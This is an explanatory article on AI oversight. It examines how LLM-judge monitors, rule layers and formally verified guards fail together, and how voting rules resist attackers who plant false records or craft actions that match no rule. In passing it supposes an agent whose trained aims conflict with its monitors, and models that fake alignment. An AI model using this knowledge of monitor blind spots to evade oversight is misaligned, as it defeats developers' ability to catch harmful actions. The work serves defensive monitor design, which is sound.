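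AI judges can be lenient toward models similar to themselves. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges scoring answers against a list of criteria also favored models from their own family.

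Kim and colleagues describe how a judge can mark a wrong answer as correct without any favouritism, because it would have given the same answer itself. Likewise, if an agent misreads a remark as permission to delete a database, a monitor built on a similar model may misread it too.

Ghanem applies Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula to an agent and its monitor. If the monitor tends to miss bad actions in the same situations in which the agent tends to take them, bad actions get through more often than we would predict by multiplying the agent's rate of bad actions by the monitor's miss rate.

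Suppose an agent acts badly in 1% of tasks and its monitor missed 10% of the bad actions in a standard test. If their errors were unrelated, 0.1% of tasks would end in a bad action that the monitor missed. But if the agent acts badly mainly when a message is easy to misread, and the monitor misreads half of those messages, the figure is 0.5%. Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own bad actions by its miss rate on independently planted ones. In this example, the ratio is 50% to 10%, or five.

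A second monitor from the agent's model family may be lenient towards the same actions as the first. The joint miss rate should therefore be measured on this agent's own bad actions, because testing on bad actions from other sources can underestimate it.

### Can whole alignment techniques fail together?

The same worry applies to the methods developers use to make the models themselves safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider "defence in depth", the strategy of stacking several imperfect protections. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly.

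Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the usual way of training models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
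- A model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model's good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

If an agent and its LLM judge both learned good behaviour through these techniques, the same condition could weaken both, leaving the judge least reliable when the agent is most dangerous.

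The strongest reply is that techniques can share a failure condition without failing together. Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, but they do not estimate that chance. Suppose one condition has a 10% chance of arising and threatens three techniques. If it always defeats all three, they fail together 10% of the time. If it has a 20% chance of defeating each one, independently of the others, they all fail together 0.08% of the time. Dung and Mai's comparison would look the same in both cases.

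Their results are also somewhat encouraging. They suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. In their assessment, the only clear threat to both is that good behaviour may fail to carry over to new situations. They left monitoring out of the comparison but consider it a promising addition because it works so differently.

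The analysis is presented as exploratory and cannot provide a failure rate, but nobody can measure how often several techniques fail together in a catastrophe that has never happened. The list of shared conditions is still a reason to doubt the ten-billion figure, even if it cannot provide a better one.

### Von Neumann's premises and learned monitors

His theorem needs a question with a definite right answer. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has one, and so do many questions about an agent's command. But clear questions do not make judges independent. On the items in Kohli's study where most people agreed, nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

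Correct inputs are harder to assess because the experiments on judges gave every judge the complete item. The correlations in the table therefore exclude misses that occur when all the monitors read the same incomplete record. Khullar and colleagues also found that a monitor can reach a different verdict even on a complete record if the record appears as part of the monitor's own conversation.

The evidence most clearly contradicts the premise that errors are independent. Repeated runs remove sampling noise, but a copy of a monitor repeats its stable errors, and judges built on different models still share many errors. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the correlation between the judges' errors at 0.39, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

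The voter, which combines the monitors' outputs, is easy to make reliable, but making it more sophisticated adds little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors from the votes. The best of these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Althoubi tested weighted voting on repeated answers from a single model, across 280 combinations of model, benchmark and weighting method, and none beat a plain majority vote.

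The last premise, that each copy is right more often than wrong on the case at hand, fails on the cases where help is most needed. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. On a set of safety-related comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, counting the few ties as errors.

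If any one monitor's alarm can stop an action, a correct minority can stop actions that a majority vote would allow. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. That correct answer is hard to use on an exam because nobody knows which model to believe, but a safety system can act on any objection if its users can tolerate the false alarms of all 15 monitors.

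## When does a different kind of monitor add more than a second copy?

Under the any-alarm rule, a new monitor lowers the miss rate only by catching bad actions that every existing monitor misses, because the system already stops the rest. A developer choosing between candidates should therefore test them on those missed actions and compare how many each one catches, rather than compare their accuracy on bad actions in general.

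For a single existing monitor with miss rate *p*₁, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the reduction in the miss rate as

*p*₁ × (1 − P(new monitor misses | first monitor misses)).

The reduction is positive whenever the new monitor stops anything the first one lets through, so correlated errors shrink the benefit without removing it. With several existing monitors, *p*₁ becomes their joint miss rate. The formula does not include the new monitor's overall miss rate.

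### A specialist against a generalist

In the following invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 bad actions. Monitor A is a general-purpose LLM judge that misses 10% of them, mostly improper payments. Monitor B is another general-purpose judge with the same miss rate. Each specialist monitor checks one kind of action and misses 5% of the bad actions of that kind. The last four columns count misses.

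| Kind of bad action | Number | A alone | A and B | A and a payments specialist | Three specialists, no generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 440 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Leaking secrets | 400 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Improper payments | 100 | 60 | 42 | 3 | 5 |
| Anything else | 60 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 65 | 43 | 107 |

On its own, the payments specialist misses 90.5% of the bad actions because it approves everything that is not a payment. But adding it to A prevents 57 misses, while adding B prevents only 35, because the payments that are hard for A to judge are also hard for B.

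The last column shows the three specialists without a generalist. They are accurate within their domains but approve all 60 actions outside those domains, so together they do slightly worse than A alone. With A added, they would miss only about 11 actions.

The payments specialist is the better addition here only because improper payments are common. If there were 10 improper payments instead of 100, the specialist would prevent about 6 misses and B would prevent about 19. An identical copy of A could prevent more misses than either if most of A's misses were due to sampling noise.

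### One rule layer and four judges

Yang's study of a rule layer and LLM judges provides real data for this comparison. It covers 1,119 labelled test actions, of which a monitor should block 560, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

Both pairs in the opening section included the Opus judge, which missed 59 of the bad actions. The Haiku judge caught 30 of those 59, and the rule layer caught 52, although the rule layer was less accurate on its own.

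The difference is larger when three judges are already in place. Each row of the next table starts with a different three of the four judges. A referral to a person counts as a miss.

| Bad actions that three judges all miss | Caught by the fourth judge | Caught by the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 17 |
| 22 | 3 | 19 |
| 25 | 6 | 22 |
| 32 | 13 | 28 |

By this count, the four judges together missed 19 bad actions. The rule layer together with a single judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge.

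### How many independent monitors is a set worth?

To compare sets of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent monitors. Let *g* be the geometric mean of the monitors' separate miss rates (for two monitors, the square root of their product). If *n* independent monitors each missed a share *g* of bad actions, they would all miss a share *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for *n* gives

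*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*).

For the Opus and Haiku judges, *g* is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so *n* is 1.32. The second judge adds about a third as much as an independent one would. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 1.25%, so *n* is 2.06. This is slightly above 2 because the pair missed slightly fewer actions together than they would if their misses were independent.

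The measure is harder to interpret when the monitors differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of bad actions and another misses 50%, including all of the first one's misses. The less accurate monitor adds nothing, but *n* is 1.54 instead of 1. The next table therefore gives the value of *n* each set would have under complete overlap. Referrals again count as misses.

| Monitors | Bad actions that all of them miss | Equivalent independent monitors | Value under complete overlap |
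|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

By this measure, four judges are worth less than one judge plus a rule layer. The value in the last row is imprecise because it is based on two misses. Unlike the beta factor, Yang's number describes what a whole set of monitors is worth.

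Using a judge from another company made little difference. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, while its pair with the rule layer scored 1.83. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this result, because the actions that are hard for text patterns can differ from those that are hard for language models.

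The pattern also held when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, some of them older. The Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and pairs with the rule layer between 1.88 and 2.18. A monitor's miss rate may therefore be less stable than its overlap with other monitors.

The data do not establish why the judges fail on the same actions. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of their excess joint failure, depending on the method, came from some actions being harder than others. Disguised commands do not seem to explain it. Two judges failed together less often on actions that used encoding or similar tricks than on other actions, although very few such cases occurred.

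Variety can also help when all the monitors use language models. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) found that a varied set of monitors beat both single monitors and a set of identical ones on coding tasks.

### Better rules that caught nothing new

Yang then added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when added to any three judges, the extended layer caught the same ones of their missed actions as the original layer had. Nearly all of the improvement was on the collection of cloud actions, where all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught.

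The new rules dealt with actions that were also easy for the judges. They made the rule layer more accurate, but they also made its remaining misses overlap more with the judges' misses. On the cloud actions, *n* for the rule layer and the Haiku judge fell from 2.03 to 1.81 (counting referrals as catches), although the number of actions that both missed did not change.

A list of 50 forbidden patterns was a much weaker monitor, missing 85.7% of bad actions on its own, but it caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had missed. These numbers are small, and the result for the cloud rules rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions. They are still enough to show that a monitor's accuracy alone can overstate or understate what it adds to other monitors. To improve a rule layer, a developer could start by listing the actions that all the judges miss and writing rules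 for them.

### Does a referral count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a person, the Claude judges referred between 2 and 17 each, and the rule layer referred 3. Yang analysed all the results twice, counting these referrals first as catches and then as misses, and reports that the choice reversed five conclusions.

| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
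|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between its misses and other judges' | 0.15–0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions it catches that the three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent independent monitors, GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Some of these are changes of degree more than reversals, but in the first four rows, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. It appeared to be by far the most accurate judge, and its errors appeared to overlap least with the other judges' errors, largely because it often referred the decision to someone else.

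The miss rate depends on the reviewer, so neither way of counting is right in general. If reviewers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would stop about 6 of the 47 actions that GPT-5.5 referred, and GPT-5.5's miss rate would be about 9%. That is close to the figure that counts every referral as a miss. A careful reviewer with time to investigate could bring the rate much nearer to 1.4%.

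### Where the rule layer fell short

The rule layer did well partly because its developers had prepared it for most of the test. It missed about 6% of the bad actions in two of the three collections, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of these and patched gaps that the other exposed. On the third, which covered cloud services, databases and similar infrastructure, it missed 46 of 87 bad actions (52.9%). Even if its errors are independent of a judge's, a monitor that misses half of all bad actions lets through half of what the judge misses.

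This removed most of the rule layer's advantage. On the largest collection, a rule layer and a judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons, counting referrals as misses. On the cloud collection, they beat two judges in only one of 12.

Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets that another team had collected. Every monitor missed most of them. Pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though still closer to independence than pairs of judges. Changing the method helps less when a collection is hard for every kind of monitor.

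The study also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Yang tested this with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one monitor misses an action when the other also misses it, divided by the odds when the other catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence. A pair counted as practically independent if its ratio was demonstrably between 0.5 and 2, and no pair met that standard. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10, because only two actions were missed by both. The data show no clear dependence but cannot rule out substantial dependence.

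Monitors that miss different actions can also raise different false alarms. The rule layer raised 17 false alarms on 246 acceptable actions, and each of the four main judges also raised at most one of those 17. Under the any-alarm rule, nearly all 17 would therefore add to the total number of false alarms.

Finally, nobody in the study was trying to get past the monitors. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed let an attacker adapt to each of seven safeguards. They could not distinguish the overlap between any two safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

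### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Testing can show that two monitors rarely fail together, but it takes a very large number of tests to show that they almost never do. If one of the monitors is extremely simple, there is another way to justify multiplying two small probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

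Either of two systems can shut down the reactor at Sizewell B on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it contained no mistakes. Its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that an engineer might claim it has no design faults. The assessor can then ask how likely that claim is to be wrong.

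Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
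3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands at once. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, but this says nothing about whether B has a flaw. The probability in step 2 is therefore *p*_A × *p*_B.

The third step would not work with two failure rates. A hard demand makes B more likely to fail on that demand, which is why Littlewood and Miller's formula needs a covariance term, but it does not make B more likely to contain a flaw. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

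If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands. The pair never fails if B is perfect, but it may fail as often as A alone if B is imperfect. The bound averages over these two possibilities, so it describes how confident an assessor can be before knowing which one is true, rather than the long-run failure rate of any particular plant.

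Assessors also have to estimate both numbers, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the plant needs, and may then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term, *C*, so that the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *C* at one in 100,000, their example gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. If *p*_A and *p*_B each fell to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total just above one in 100,000. As with the beta factor, the shared part soon accounts for most of the failures.

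### Perfect at checking what?

The argument also applies to a system in which one part does all the work and a simple monitor watches it and raises an alarm, much like an AI agent and its monitor. Excluding failures in shared equipment, such as sensors, the rate of undetected failures is at most the working part's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

But even a perfect monitor checks only the property its designers specified, and that property may be the wrong one. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case from American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, as specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

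A poorly chosen check can also fail to prevent a dangerous situation. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and would probably cause few false alarms.

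The property a monitor checks matches the real danger better in some cases than in others. The property therefore has its own failure rate, and proving that the monitor checks it correctly does not reduce that rate.

### Could a monitor of AI behaviour qualify?

An LLM judge could not qualify as perfect, because a single known miss rules that out. Yang's judges each missed between 8 and 95 bad actions, even when referrals counted as catches. The rule layer is not perfect either if it is meant to stop every bad action, though a monitor with a narrower task might be.

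*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments to show which restrictions fixed rules can enforce exactly. These include a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Fixed rules cannot exactly enforce a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, because someone or something has to judge what counts as personal information, and that judgement can be wrong.

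Ray proves that fixed rules can enforce a policy without blocking anything acceptable only if each violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor must also be able to recognise that moment from the facts it receives and the history it keeps. This excludes some policies that sound precise, such as "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment", because the monitor has to decide on the payment before it can know whether the confirmation will come. When a policy depends on a fallible judgement, combining monitors that read the same information cannot improve on the best trade-off between misses and false alarms that the information allows.

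*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor close to Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel. It checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues proved that the monitor allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. The policies for simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms contain 45 rules. Agents without the monitor carried out at least 33 calls that these rules forbid, and agents with it carried out none.

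The proof applies only if the monitor receives accurate facts and every call passes through it. It also covers only the parts of the written policies that the researchers could turn into checks on tool calls. To look for other violations, Sankar and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the agents' behaviour with the full written policies. The judge found a violation in 9.7% of sessions without the monitor and in 5.6% with it. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but the written policies contain requirements that the formal rules leave out.

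Strict rules can also stop useful work. In a second test, the monitor let agents read records but not change anything, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the ordinary tasks required no changes, success stayed the same.

As a rough example of how such a monitor fits into a larger set, suppose an agent attempts a bad action in 1% of tasks, and 70% of those actions break a formal rule. If the rule monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, at most 0.007% of tasks end in a rule violation that gets through. The monitor allows the other 30% of bad actions, which occur in 0.3% of tasks. Adding an LLM judge that misses 10% of these would cut that to 0.03%, for a total of at most 0.037%. The judge alone, with the same miss rate on all bad actions, would let through 0.1%. Most of the remaining risk comes from actions that the formal rules do not cover,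 so a better proof would reduce it only slightly.

### Guards simple enough to assure

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build a general approach on this idea. They argue that engineers cannot understand an AI component well enough to certify it for critical uses, and should instead certify simpler monitors, called guards, that surround it. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI and engineers have verified the guard by conventional means.

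The main difficulty is that a different kind of monitor needs its own information about the surroundings. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a set area by checking its position and taking over when it strays. A self-driving car is harder to monitor because the monitor has to detect pedestrians, which takes machine learning to do reliably. Without machine learning, the monitor can do little more than brake hard when something is in the way. That may prevent some collisions but not others, and it makes the ride unpleasant if it happens often.

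Bloomfield and Rushby's solution is to put a second AI system between the main one and the simple guard. This middle layer handles most dangerous situations early and smoothly, so the simple guard rarely has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of the two AI systems, because some situations are hard for any system. Their safety case depends on the simple guard. The middle layer only has to work well enough to keep emergency stops rare, and ordinary testing can show that it does.

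They also propose using several simple guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as heavy traffic or an open motorway. A detector identifies the conditions and selects the matching guard. This reduces needless interventions, but safety then depends on the detector, because a wrong choice leaves the car with a guard designed for a different situation. Running all the guards at once under the any-alarm rule would avoid that risk but cause more false alarms.

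General-purpose language models are the hardest case. Someone who asks a model to rewrite a text may be a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising a copied essay. The text can be the same either way, so a guard that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that general rules can give strong protection here and recommend that developers build guards for each application.

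Developers can also change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which doesn't need AI to recognise other traffic if it runs on its own track. A developer could give an AI agent a payment account with a fixed balance. The bank can enforce that limit without judging what any payment is for.

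## Which approvals should count when an attacker can choose the inputs?

The miss rates in the earlier sections are averages over a fixed collection of actions. A developer can use them to estimate future misses if future actions resemble that collection, but an attacker can choose actions that do not. Yang's rule layer and one of the judges both missed only 7 of 560 bad actions, but an attacker who discovered one of those seven could use it every time.

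Two sets of monitors with the same average joint miss rate can therefore give very different protection against an attacker. In both of the invented populations compared earlier, a pair of monitors jointly misses 5.24% of bad actions. In one, some actions defeat every monitor, so an attacker who finds one of them always succeeds. In the other, the hardest actions defeat each monitor independently about half the time, so an attacker who uses only those gets past two monitors on 29% of attempts and past ten on 0.2%. Knowing which monitors an attacker can fool with the same input is therefore much more important to the developer than knowing how often they fail together on typical inputs.

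The attacker may be an outsider who feeds the agent false information, or the agent itself, if training has left it with aims that the monitors obstruct.

### Does reliability engineering still apply?

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes reliability engineering as the long-term management of risk from equipment failure. Unlike an attacker, equipment does not look for weak points in the safeguards. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can reveal accidental damage to the file, but it does not protect against someone who alters the file and computes a new checksum to match. Researchers disagree about how much of reliability engineering still applies when someone causes failures deliberately.

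Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from a bigger Godzilla. Wentworth objects that such plans are brittle. People use an AI overseer because they cannot spot the problems themselves, so nobody will notice those problems if the overseer fails.

Several readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Memory chips correct errors, and data centres keep running when disks fail. One reader argued that every added safeguard makes it less likely that all of them fail at once, unless their failures coincide perfectly. Wentworth answered that this is true only if the new safeguard cannot itself cause a failure, and added that error-correcting codes rest on a well-tested theory of information, while nothing comparable exists for AI. Another reader thought computer security was a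 better comparison than hardware, because redundancy works when failures are random and mostly independent, but a capable AI would steer towards the cases where the safeguards fail together.

The dispute resumed in 2026. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had called it a mistake for AI safety researchers to reject the safety practices of other fields. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied that those practices start from an exact description of what a system should do. A bridge, for example, must not fall down or sway too far under a stated load and wind. Nobody could write such a description for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

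Byrnes also distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. Language models can likewise be very reliable at a particular task, yet after years of trying, nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules. Byrnes wants the rigour of high-reliability engineering for advanced AI, and thinks the field is nowhere near achieving it.

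Commenters defended more modest uses, such as making a model highly reliable at one narrow task or building a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can analyse such a switch without understanding the AI inside the data centre. Commenters also argued that if 99.9% of an AI's copies behaved well, the rest would pose a familiar problem of unreliable components.

The sceptics are right that a designer can't multiply two monitors' miss rates and expect the product to hold against an attacker. Redundancy may still be useful, but the designer has to justify it in a way that does not depend on average rates. Computer scientists worked out such a way in the 1990s for services that run on many servers.

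### Listing the sets that may fail together

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied data stored on several servers, some of which an attacker may control. A server under the attacker's control can return anything, including plausible false data. Malkhi and Reiter model this threat with a list of sets of servers, which they call a fail-prone system, and assume that all the faulty servers in any one incident belong to a single set on the list.

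The common assumption that at most two of five servers fail is a special case in which the list contains every pair. A longer or more uneven list can include what the designer knows about shared weaknesses. The same attack may compromise all the servers that run the same software, and one person may gain control of all the servers in a building, so each of these groups would be a set on the list.

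Someone who reads the data accepts a value only if the servers that returned it do not all belong to one listed set of servers that could fail together. At least one of them must then be working correctly. The number of servers that agree does not matter by itself, so agreement among three servers that could not all have failed together is better evidence than agreement among ten that could have.

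Hirt and Maurer independently developed the same idea in cryptography, and *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) identifies the two versions as equivalent. Neither uses probabilities. The guarantee holds against any attacker whose reach stays within the list, but it can fail completely if the attacker reaches beyond it.

### Nine monitors and one attack

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies the theory to AI monitors that decide whether a payment goes ahead. Suppose there are nine monitors, one for each combination of three language model families and three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. An attacker can compromise one family, which fools all the monitors in it, and one record, which fools all the monitors that read it.

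| | Invoice | Supplier record | Supplier's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| Family B | fooled | correct | correct |
| Family C | fooled | correct | correct |

Here the attacker has compromised family A and the invoice. A majority of the monitors, five of nine, approve a fraudulent payment, so it goes through.

The list for this example has nine sets of five monitors, one set for each combination of family and record. Under Malkhi and Reiter's principle, the payment goes ahead only if no single set contains all the monitors that approve it. One set contains all five fooled monitors, so the system refuses the payment.

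The attacker might instead use the same power to make five monitors object to a correct payment. The four in the lower right of the table would still approve. The payment would go ahead because those four come from two families and read two records, so no combination of one family and one record covers them all. Even three approvals can be enough, and count for more than the five in the table, if no two of the three monitors share a family or a record.

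No fixed number of approvals works, because the system would have to require at least six to stop the fraud, but only four monitors approve the correct payment. Weighting some monitors more than others doesn't help either. Each monitor belongs to five of the nine listed sets, so a listed set has on average five ninths of the total weight, and at least one has at least that much. The system must refuse a payment that only the monitors in that set approve, yet accept one that only the monitors outside it approve, even though those outside have at most four ninths of the weight.

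A majority count can work again with a larger grid. With four families and four records, the same kind of attack fools 7 of 16 monitors, so the other 9 still form a majority. But the developer has to find a fourth independent record and run 16 monitors.

### When no rule can work

Zanolini calls a rule safe if it never executes a bad action and live if it always executes a good one. Suppose one list gives both the sets of monitors an attacker can make approve a bad action and the sets it can make reject a good one. Then a safe and live rule exists if and only if no two sets on the list together contain every monitor.

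To see why, suppose that two listed sets, F and G, together contain every monitor. All the monitors in G approve a payment, and all the others, which belong to F, object. The payment may be fraudulent and the attacker may have fooled G, or it may be correct and the attacker may have fooled the monitors that object. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on the verdicts will be wrong in one of them.

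The nine monitors pass this test because two attacks cover at most two families and two records, which always leaves out the monitor from the third family that reads the third record. With only two families and two records, two attacks could cover all four monitors, and no voting rule would be both safe and live.

The any-alarm rule is safe as long as no attack fools every monitor. But it is a poor choice against an attacker who wants to stop good actions, because that attacker needs to fool only one monitor. This weakness did not show up in the earlier calculations, where false alarms were accidental.

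A developer also has to know what the monitors share, which may not be obvious from the outside. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts how many separate faults it would take to affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five and three of the reviewers rely on the same outdated data, one fault is enough to authorise it.

Suppose that two reviewers must both approve an action, and each gets its data through a different interface. If someone then discovers that both interfaces query the same database, the count of independent supports for the action falls from two to one. He and Yu prove that discovering a shared cause can lower this count but never raise it.

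He and Yu also prove that adding reviewers does not raise the count if the required number of approvals stays the same. Any three reviewers who could authorise the action before can still authorise it when there are fifty. To raise the count, the developer has to change the evidence behind the approvals or the rule itself. These results come from proofs and simulations, and the count covers only wrongful approvals, so a system could score well on it and still refuse every good action.

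### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Zanolini tested how real monitors fail under attack by pairing each of four small language models (from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families) with each of the three records, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor received the user's request, the proposed payment and its own record, then approved or objected. The suppliers and payments were fictional.

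Zanolini pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria, fixing them before collecting any attack data. The first study, with 2,200 test items, assumed a single list of sets of monitors that fail together, and its results refuted the prediction. Two of the measured sets together contained all twelve monitors, which by the condition above would mean that no rule could be both safe and live.

However, both sets came from attacks that made monitors object to correct payments. Neither set of monitors could be fooled into approving a fraud. Zanolini therefore split the list into one for wrong approvals and one for wrong refusals, and froze new predictions for a second study with 6,560 new items.

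The condition is weaker with two lists, one of the sets of monitors that an attack can make refuse a correct payment, and one of the sets that an attack can fool into approving a fraud. No set from the first list and set from the second may together contain every monitor. Otherwise, when an attack made the first set refuse a correct payment, the only monitors still approving it would be ones that a different attack could fool into approving a fraud.

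The second study confirmed that wrong approvals and wrong refusals are shared by different sets of monitors. The sets that an attack could reliably fool into approving a fraud were exactly the four monitors that read the invoice, the four that read the supplier record and the four that read the website. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraudulent items, all the monitors that wrongly approved read the same record. The largest sets that wrongly refused contained eight to ten monitors and included readers of all three records.

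The first half of this result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a false record can mislead only the monitors that read it. The experiment did establish that attacks on the text that all twelve monitors read never reliably produced approvals of fraud. If they had, the wrong approvals would have spread across records too.

### Two records or two model families

If the monitors that wrongly approve a payment all read the same record, the system can block the payment by requiring approvals from monitors that read at least two different records. This rule doesn't require estimating which models are easy to fool. Zanolini compared it with rules that count or weight votes, choosing each rule's settings on half of the attacks and testing it on the other half.

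| Payment goes ahead if | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve approve (any-alarm rule) | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| At least seven approve (majority) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Weighted vote, the best counting rule | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvers come from two model families | 31.1% | 4.6% |
| Approvers read two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |

At equal safety, the two-record rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments and the best counting rule blocked 7.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. These rates come from a test in which most items carried an attack. All of the rules would block fewer payments in ordinary use.

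The majority and any-alarm rules did badly because an attacker could easily make some models refuse. If an attack makes ten of the twelve monitors object, only two approvals remain, far short of a majority. The two-record rule can still approve if the two approving monitors read different records.

The fifth row shows that using different models is not enough. Requiring approvals from two model families let through nearly a third of the frauds, because a false record could fool all four families that read it. Under these attacks, pairs of monitors that shared a record tended to be fooled together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while sharing a model family had practically no effect (0.01). The studies of ordinary errors, by contrast, found more overlap within a family than across families.

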